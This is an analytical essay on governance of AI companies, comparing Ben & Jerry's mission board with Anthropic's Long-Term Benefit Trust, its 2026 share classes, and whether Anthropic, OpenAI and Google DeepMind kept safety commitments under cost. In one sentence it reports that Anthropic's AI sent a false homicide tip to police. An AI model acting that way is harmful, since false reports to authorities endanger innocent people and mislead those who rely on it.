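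The first two premises apply to almost every charity's board, and most charities avoid public disaster. The argument therefore depends on how guardians behave at companies with investors. Fried and Reiter offer two bad cases, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

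### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it on openly progressive principles. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 and became its only shareholder.

To get the deal, Unilever agreed to divide power in an unusual way. It appointed the chief executive, who ran operations and finances, while an independent board of 11 looked after the social mission, the brand's integrity and charitable giving. Unilever filled two of the board seats. The other nine directors, known as "Class I" directors, elected one another and could be removed only at the request of a majority of their own group. The board could also stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in a way it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's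 integrity.

The purpose was far more precise than an AI company's. The merger documents listed 11 priorities, such as sustainable sourcing, support for non-profits and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. The mission could evolve only in ways consistent with its history, and the company's articles described it as both "progressive" and "nonpartisan".

For two decades the arrangement worked well enough that the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that this would betray the social mission, and that Unilever kept the factory open.

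### The Israel decision of 2021

Since the late 1980s a local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence in Israel and in the territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. Activists pressed the board to end sales in those territories, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan for this. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so ending sales in the territories would in practice mean ending them in Israel too.

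On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022, because sales in the territories were inconsistent with its values. Its chief executive, appointed by Unilever, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted that promise, and it told NBC that Unilever had violated the acquisition agreement.

At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued both companies. The activist investor Nelson Peltz advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott, and joined Unilever's board in July 2022. By then Unilever had found a way round the independent directors:

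| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Unilever settles with Zinger by giving him the business in Israel and the territories, with rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. |
| July 2022 | The independent board sues Unilever over the transfer. |
| December 2022 | They settle. Unilever promises $5 million for human rights groups and purchases from Palestinian almond growers. |
| November 2024 | The board sues again, alleging that Unilever has blocked donations and public statements. |
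| June 2025 | Unilever stops funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying that its trustees have resisted an audit. |
| December 2025 | Unilever completes the spin-off of its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. New term limits remove the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other Class I directors. |
| January 2026 | The remaining Class I directors have resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Former directors ask a court to let them challenge the changes. |

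### How much the case proves

Fried and Reiter attribute too much of Unilever's trouble to the guardians. They point out that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same period, and the news report they cite for the fall attributed it to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund, whose sale they highlight, held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of the company. Unilever's chief executive announced in September 2022 that he would retire, but a failed bid for a business of the drug maker GSK had also weakened his position.

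Their argument about the mission is stronger. The directors wanted the ice cream out of Israel, but a licensee whose contract was about to expire became an owner who can sell it there for as long as he likes. Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on the almonds or the farmers who grow them. That was a gain for the directors and a benefit to the farmers, but it was not what the directors had said their mission required.

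The division of power explains much of the failure. The guardians could announce that a licence would end, but Unilever controlled the assets and could dispose of them. The guardians had enough power to try, but might have needed more to succeed. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had full legal control and still lost, because the staff could leave. In both cases the guardians misjudged what others could do in response, which is a different problem from being unaccountable.

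The precise wording did not settle the dispute either. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside the company's historical mission and was hardly nonpartisan, while the directors considered it part of their primary responsibility. No neutral person could settle the question quickly, and a guardian needs someone who can rule on the limits of its authority before a dispute does damage.

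It is also doubtful that these guardians were as secure as Fried and Reiter suppose. If the new term limits are lawful, an owner could always have removed long-serving directors by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the limits' legality is disputed and that everyone, including Unilever, acted for more than four years as though the directors could not be removed. They describe that behavior fairly, but the founders' safeguard may still have had this flaw from the start.

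### Whether Ben & Jerry's was the first

Fried and Reiter claim that before OpenAI and Anthropic, only Ben & Jerry's had used such guardians. Danish enterprise foundations seem to be a counterexample. They have controlled listed companies for decades, their boards often choose their own members, and outside investors cannot outvote the foundations.

Fried and Reiter answer this objection by examining Hershey and Novo Nordisk, and conclude that the controlling bodies want much the same thing as investors. Hershey's trustees must keep funding a school, and would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four objectives. One is to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, which in their view the foundation achieves by keeping control. The others are to support medical research, diabetes hospitals in Denmark,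 and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which require dividends. They suggest in a footnote that the same analysis may cover most or all Danish foundation-owned companies. They exclude Bosch and Patagonia for a different reason, which is that neither has outside investors seeking a return.

The distinction holds for the conflict that matters most at an AI company. Novo Nordisk's foundation does not exist to stop the company selling a profitable drug, whereas an AI company's guardians may have to block a profitable model. The distinction holds less well when someone wants to buy the company. Hershey's shareholders gained from news of a possible sale in 2002, and a foundation with a duty to preserve its company would deny them that gain. Fried and Reiter themselves note that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's control deters takeover bids and insulates the company from market pressure,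 so it does override investors, even if rarely.

Tony's Chocolonely is a smaller exception because its self-appointed mission guardians protect only the mission statement and cannot decide how much profit the company gives up.

A narrower version of the claim, which Fried and Reiter also use, still holds. As far as they can tell, no other company combined outside investors with guardians whose mission was expected from the start to conflict sharply with investors' interests. Their evidence is thinner than "two failures out of three" suggests, because they left out companies where guardians and investors mostly agree. The two failures are a warning about guardians with an expensive mission, which Anthropic's trustees also have, but they don't establish a failure rate for guardians in general.

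### Anthropic's trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic created its trust in 2023, after the fight at Ben & Jerry's had begun and before OpenAI's crisis. Anthropic wanted its directors to have a reason to weigh the public interest at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company. It amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold and which exists to elect directors. The stock pays no dividends and receives nothing if the company closes.

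The trust gained board seats in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors. It would gain a second seat by May 2026, or sooner if Anthropic had raised $5 billion, and a third by May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic passed both amounts early. The board later grew to seven, with four seats for the trust. Investors cannot easily outnumber the trust's directors by adding seats, because the board may not change size without the trust's consent unless the trust elects at least half of any new directors.

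Anthropic picked the first five trustees, who included Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Trustees serve one-year terms, and those in office choose new ones after consulting the company. Lichtenberg lists four trustees in October 2026, with one seat empty:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair and the only one left from the original five, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
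- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The list supports his view, since none of the four is known mainly for AI safety work. Trustees who choose directors don't have to test models themselves, but they need to recognise when executives are giving them unwarranted reassurance.

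Their power is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself. Anthropic's trustees would be slower in an emergency, but they may be less likely to interfere in decisions they don't understand.

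The trust also doesn't have to put the mission first. Fried and Reiter point out that its purposes mirror the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, so the trustees could lawfully favour investors every time. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to favour investors on questions of safety.

### The investors' override

The 2023 design let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, describe this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. The required majority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful, but Anthropic did not publish the figure.

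Fried and Reiter call the failsafe a "kill switch" and think it made Anthropic safer for investors than OpenAI, because trustees who might lose their positions would be less likely to act recklessly. They also expect that investors would hesitate to use it if humanity were really in danger, if only because they would fear public anger or government intervention.

That expectation seems too optimistic, because in the cases that matter, people will disagree about whether the danger is real. Before an accident, a cautious trustee costs investors money whether or not the caution is justified, and investors have a financial reason to assume it isn't. The switch could also influence decisions without being used, since directors would know it was there. Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

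Others suspected early on that the trust had no power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post that first appeared on the website AI Lab Watch, points out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on unpublished terms. It argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The evidence did not show that the trust was powerless, because an override that needs 90 per cent of votes is much harder to pass than one that needs 55 per cent. But outsiders could not check the threshold, and a company that asks the public to trust its safeguard should expect people to assume the worst about terms it keeps secret.

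The founders' shares gave the trust some protection. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven founders held slightly less than 2 per cent of Anthropic early in 2026, or a little under 14 per cent together. If the override had required more than about 86 per cent of the stock, they could have blocked it alone.

Investors also had a check within the board. Certain decisions, listed in a private agreement, required either 61 per cent of the directors or the consent of a director elected by preferred shareholders. The trust's four of the seven seats make up 57 per cent, so its directors could not pass those decisions alone. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum writer called loops (2026) reports that the company's certificate of incorporation no longer contained this rule by October 2026.

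The same post describes a more ordinary weakness, a vacant seat. Jay Kreps, one of the directors elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break most ties. For roughly five months, the trust's directors could therefore be outvoted, even though the trust had the right to fill a majority of the seats.

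### Share classes at the November 2026 listing

Anthropic reorganised its voting rights before it sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the company wanted to insulate its leaders, who had never had extra votes, from outside shareholder pressure. In September the company asked existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

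The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share but at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
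| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | General shareholder matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders have no vote on the trust's directors, so the 50.1 per cent does not apply to those seats. The trust has no vote on general matters. According to Lichtenberg, the prospectus warns Class A holders that they will usually be unable to change the result of a vote. Their votes can still affect the result if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, because its votes then follow the split among Class A holders.

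New stock issues cannot dilute Class F, so the founders keep their majority however much money Anthropic raises. Their ownership stake is much smaller. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of Anthropic, which implies some 17 billion shares in total. The founders' seven holdings of about 240 million shares each would then be about a tenth of the company.

Management also votes some shares that others own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amodei votes the shares of two charities under proxies they cannot revoke. A donor can therefore give stock to charity and keep control of the votes.

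Class F disappears once the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class T has no end date, so if nothing else changed, the trust would still elect four directors and public shareholders would then elect three. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left.

### Who can overrule the trust now

In early October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Rijo reports that Anthropic then published the trust and founder agreements with the prospectus. This met one of its critics' main demands three years late.

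Mowshowitz, who went through the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees presumably get their share of this power from Class E stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as a planned source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Employees who join a competitor lose this stock.

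If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the power to override the trustees has moved from investors to the people who run the company. The main threat to the trustees under the 2023 design was investors who thought the company was giving up too much profit, whereas now it is the founders, if they can win over the staff. An outside fund that objects to the delay of a model can sell its shares, but it can no longer hope to assemble a supermajority against the trustees.

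This change also undercuts Fried and Reiter's prediction, in the summary of their paper, that companies installing guardians in future will copy Anthropic's investor kill switch. Within months, Anthropic, the only company they had found with such a switch, appears to have taken it away from outside investors. Anthropic was growing fast enough to persuade investors to go without the switch, but few founders can do that, so the prediction may still prove right about other companies.

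At OpenAI in 2023, employees reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal way to take part in a similar decision. This is more orderly than a mass resignation and gives the trustees a reason to explain themselves to staff before they act. But if founders and staff want to release a model that the trustees consider unsafe, they can vote to overrule the trust, even though they are the people it is meant to restrain.

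At OpenAI, outside shareholders have a weaker remedy. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. The Foundation chooses the replacements, so shareholders cannot use this power to take control from the Foundation.

### Anthropic and the four questions

Anthropic separates control from profit only in part, as the four questions about steward-ownership show.

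The trust and the founders share control. The trust elects most of the board, while the founders, who include the chief executive, choose the other directors and decide general votes. Only the trustees have no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's structure does fairly well at preventing control from being sold or inherited. Trustees serve one-year terms and have nothing to sell. The Class F share depends on at least three of the original founders remaining, so it cannot pass through their families for generations as a dual-class stake might.

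Anthropic departs most clearly from steward-ownership in its treatment of profits. It has no general asset lock and does not cap what holders of Class A and Class N stock may earn. The Public Benefit Fund's 5 per cent sends some of the value to charity, much as the OpenAI Foundation's larger stake does, but about 95 per cent remains outside the fund. The ban on profits covers the trustees and particular classes of stock, but does not extend to everyone who has control.

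Directors elected by the trust could protect Anthropic's public benefit purpose by refusing to propose its removal from the company's certificate. But that protection lasts only as long as the trust does, and founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust. No public authority has to approve, and because Anthropic was never a charity, an attorney general could not defend its assets as charitable ones.

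Anthropic is therefore not steward-owned under either the German or the Dutch interpretation. Its trust shares one element with steward-ownership, guardians without a stake, but the company is founder-controlled and has ordinary investors.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

One argument for founder control is that Anthropic's listing let anyone buy its stock, including funds that want higher profits next quarter. Earlier investors had bought into a private company knowing about its trust. A shareholder override would have become more dangerous as ownership spread. With 50.1 per cent of the votes, the founders can ignore a campaign like the one Peltz waged at Unilever and accept a costly delay without fearing that shareholders will replace the directors they chose.

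Founders also know the technology better than part-time trustees do. Casting the Class F vote takes a majority of the seven founders, so none of them can do it alone. If they can't form a majority, the decision goes to public shareholders. When enough founders have left, the trust takes over from them, whereas many founder-controlled companies have no plan for their founders' departure.

But founder control protects the mission only as long as the founders want to pursue it. It removes the threat of impatient shareholders but makes the company more dependent on the judgement of seven people who hold fortunes in its stock. They may come to believe sincerely that Anthropic must release a model quickly to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Shareholders could not stop them, and although the trust's directors could try, the founders might then appeal to employees whose shares would gain value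 from the release.

Voting control also protects the founders less from investors' funding conditions than from investors' votes. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Google's Class N stock gives it no say in electing directors, but Anthropic still has to care about those targets if it needs the money.

The new structure probably protects the mission better from outside investors and worse from Anthropic's own leaders. That would be a good trade if investors were the main danger, but the founders make the daily decisions about which models to build and how fast, and trustees are most useful when they can restrain whoever makes those decisions. A better arrangement would have kept the founders' protection from shareholders while requiring someone outside the company, such as a court, to approve any vote to overrule the trustees.

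The timing makes this worse, because the trust becomes strongest only after most of the founders have gone, which could take decades. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves its successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the plan succeeds, Anthropic will make its most dangerous decisions while the founders can still overrule the trust.

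## Whether AI companies kept their commitments when it cost them

The rules on who can overrule whom at OpenAI and Anthropic matter only if they change what the companies do. Both companies, and Google DeepMind, have made promises about safety or military work that later conflicted with their business interests. How they responded is some evidence of whether ownership structures hold a company to its mission.

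### What counts as a kept commitment

A kept commitment meets four conditions:

1. It was specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had broken it.
2. The company made it before the pressure to break it arose.
3. Honouring it cost the company money, customers or time.
4. The company honoured it.

Missions such as benefiting humanity fail the first condition, and so do some promises that sound more definite. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls this an "assist clause". But OpenAI decides which rivals share its values, and nobody can measure how close a rival is to building it.

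Other promises fail because companies give up nothing by keeping them. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the document recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Within three weeks of the signing, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*.

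AI companies make their most detailed promises in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they kept their promises.

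California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what legally counts as a violation. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about twelve minutes of its revenue. The law also gives companies a small reason to write vaguer frameworks.

A company may also openly withdraw a promise before it has to keep it. That is more honest than breaking the promise in secret, but the promise still doesn't restrain the company in the situation it was written for.

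A company's structure played a documented part in a decision if a shareholder, director or trustee used a power they would not have had in an ordinary company, or if the decision-makers cited a duty that an ordinary company would not have. Without such evidence, the founders, staff, customers or governments involved better explain the decision.

### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

In November 2026 the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque published a comparison of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic through the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. Lévesque asks whether the companies' different structures affect what they do. They are useful to compare because they state similar missions but have different legal forms. OpenAI's changes of form also make it possible to compare the company with itself over time.

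She compares each structure with the company's conduct and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", settling conflicts in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of building AI, which keeps the companies dependent on investors. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in those nine months, despite its $33.2 billion in revenue. In a summary released two weeks before the report, Lévesque (2026, *Coming Soon*) adds that structure alone does not make companies act on their missions, and that stock market listings will further weaken their incentives to do so.

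If three companies with different structures behave alike, structure probably isn't the main influence on them. But they compete for the same customers, engineers and chips, so structure could have an effect too small to notice under those shared pressures. The claim that they always choose financial interest is too strong, because Anthropic refused a demand from the American military at considerable cost.

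For enforcement, Lévesque looks to civil society, shareholder activism and the accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. Securities law punishes misleading statements to investors, so it could penalize a company for claiming to test its models in ways it doesn't, though any damages would go to investors. It would do nothing about a company that openly announced it was cutting its tests.

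Activists would also struggle to enforce the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce them only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. A charity could probably never afford that stake, and a fund large enough to qualify would seldom want the trustees to be stricter.

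### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic wrote that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

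Anthropic did carry out one stage of this plan. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of its models. Anthropic had made this fairly specific promise in advance, and the filters took real work, though it later described the cost as reasonable. Earlier that month, however, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend on insiders stealing a model. That may be right, but changing the standard just before having to meet it makes Anthropic's compliance less convincing.

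On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

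Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The federal government had also done little about AI safety. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest security that Anthropic might have needed, against the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

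Outside reactions depended on whether people thought Anthropic had ever made a firm promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned it might if rivals made no similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself not to change course. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless.

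The wording of the old policy partly supports Karnofsky. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause through the policy's versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise had already become much weaker by October 2024, though few people noticed at the time.

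Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the promise but later accepted it. They reason that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its models added. Dropping the promise openly seemed better to them than either. They still worry that a company that publishes a report admitting high risk and releases the model anyway will cause far less alarm than one that stops work.

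Their preference for honesty is sound advice for Anthropic in 2026. But the withdrawn promise to pause is discouraging evidence about whether companies keep commitments, because pausing was the part of the policy that would have required the largest sacrifice. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced on, had "not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before having to choose whether to keep it.

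Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds two promises to delay highly capable models. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies if even one competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be most tempted to hurry.

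Anthropic replaced the pause mainly with openness. It publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals it describes as public but not binding. One goal was to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic kept a specific promise, but testing existing filters more thoroughly doesn't require it to give up a product, and it judged the result itself.

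### What the trust did about the pause

Since 2023, Anthropic's board has had to consult the trustees of the company's trust before changing the policy, as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* explains, but it doesn't need their consent. TIME reported that Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously, so the directors elected by the trust also voted for it. The trustees may have agreed with the change or privately asked for improvements. Either way, their power to choose directors did not preserve the company's best-known safety promise.

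The new policy gives the trustees a limited veto. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger rivals already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide. The veto applies where it could be most useful, since a company could justify almost any release by saying that others are doing the same.

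The approval rule in Anthropic's policy has two weak points. The policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases, judge whether the argument about rivals plays a "major role". The board also only has to consult the trust before changing the rule. Anthropic revises the policy routinely and had issued four more versions by 8 July 2026.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it kept a different commitment under heavier pressure. Since July 2025 it had held a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department. The terms barred the department from using Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted permission for any lawful use, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February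 2026 to agree.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. Anthropic risked losing its sales to every firm that works for the military, and those sales were worth much more than the contract. It sued in March.

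This case meets all four conditions. An outsider can tell whether a contract permits a given use, Anthropic had set the limits before the ultimatum, and it lost a large customer by refusing. But the promise was narrow. Anthropic accepted most military work, and Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was too unreliable for them. The refusal also helped Anthropic somewhat commercially, as its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend.

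OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Altman said it contained the same two prohibitions, but OpenAI had accepted the "lawful use" standard that Anthropic rejected. After criticism, OpenAI amended the contract within days. It had already deleted a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, when its nonprofit had full legal control.

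Anthropic's structure does not clearly explain the difference. Directors of a public benefit corporation may sacrifice profit for the mission, but OpenAI Group was also a public benefit corporation by then, and courts give directors of ordinary companies wide freedom to turn down a customer. Amodei's role is documented, but there is no public record of the trust making or blocking the decision. Staff in the industry visibly supported him, including Google and OpenAI employees who signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits.

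The timing makes structure an even less likely explanation. Anthropic had the same trust, board and founders on 24 February, when it gave up the pause, as on 26 February, when it defied the Pentagon. The explanation must therefore lie in a difference between the two promises. Anthropic could roughly estimate what refusing one customer would cost, while a pause might have lasted indefinitely as rivals moved ahead. The founders may also have cared more about the limits on weapons and surveillance than about the pause.

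### Mythos Preview and the pause of November 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

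The restriction on Mythos probably cost Anthropic some sales over those two months. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 averaged about $11 billion per ninety days. If holding back a model for ninety days cut sales by a tenth, the company would lose $1.1 billion in revenue, nearly as much as its operating loss for the first nine months of the year. The actual amount lost by restricting Mythos is unknown and could be much smaller, because customers could still buy Anthropic's other models.

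Mythos, though, is a case of restraint rather than of a kept commitment. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had removed the references to cyber operations from its policy two months earlier, in version 3.0. Anthropic therefore chose to hold the model back in April without a clear requirement in its policy. The decision counts in favour of its leaders' judgement and shows that a company can withhold a valuable product, but it is little evidence of whether a written promise would have bound leaders who wanted to release the model.

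Anthropic's motives may also have been mixed, since holding the model back could have served its business as well as its mission. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls the company the industry's "self-appointed safety leader", and a reputation for caution is worth money to a company in that position.

In the newest case, Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). He announced the pause 12 days after the company sold shares to the public, when a chief executive normally tries hardest to avoid disappointing investors.

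If the pause lasts while competitors release better models, it will be the most expensive restraint any of the three companies has shown. But halting general release does not by itself stop Anthropic from training new models or using them internally, and some of the risks its own policy describes arise inside the company. It is also too early to tell whether Anthropic was honouring its promise to delay when it has a clear lead or making a new decision. The founders' 50.1 per cent of general votes may have made the announcement easier, because outside shareholders cannot punish them for it. If so, the company's structure helped, but through founder control more than through the trust.

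### The computing power OpenAI promised its safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years. Computing power was OpenAI's scarcest resource, and whatever the team used could not be used to serve customers or train the next product.

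The promise covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later, so it was more modest than it sounded. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, that fifth would be less than 1 per cent of the total after three years. The wording also left open whether the team would get its share at once or gradually.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing 20 per cent. OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm or refute this. On the available evidence, it broke the promise within a year, when the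 nonprofit board had full control and no investor could vote.

That board had the power to insist that OpenAI keep the promise, but nothing suggests that it did. Sutskever was on the board when OpenAI made the pledge but lost his seat after Altman's return in November 2023, about four months into the four-year promise. That left nobody from the team on the board. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen list the "superalignment defection" among the problems that resulted from OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a business. Ordinary management explains it at least as well as that structure does, since executives allocate chips every day and a board usually hears about these decisions only if somebody complains.

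A nonprofit in control did not stop managers from giving a safety project too few chips, because its powers covered appointments and major transactions but not how chips were allocated each week. Anthropic's trust, which acts through the directors it elects, would face the same difficulty.

### The clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

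These conditions make the clause better than having none, since a company without one could copy a careless rival without saying so. But OpenAI itself judges whether all four are met. The third is also easy to meet when a rival's dangerous model is already on sale, because one more such model may seem to add little risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could fall across the industry as each company points to the others.

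The clause makes OpenAI's commitment to its safeguards conditional on how its rivals behave. OpenAI announced this exception in advance, so the clause does not count as a broken commitment. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used the exception.

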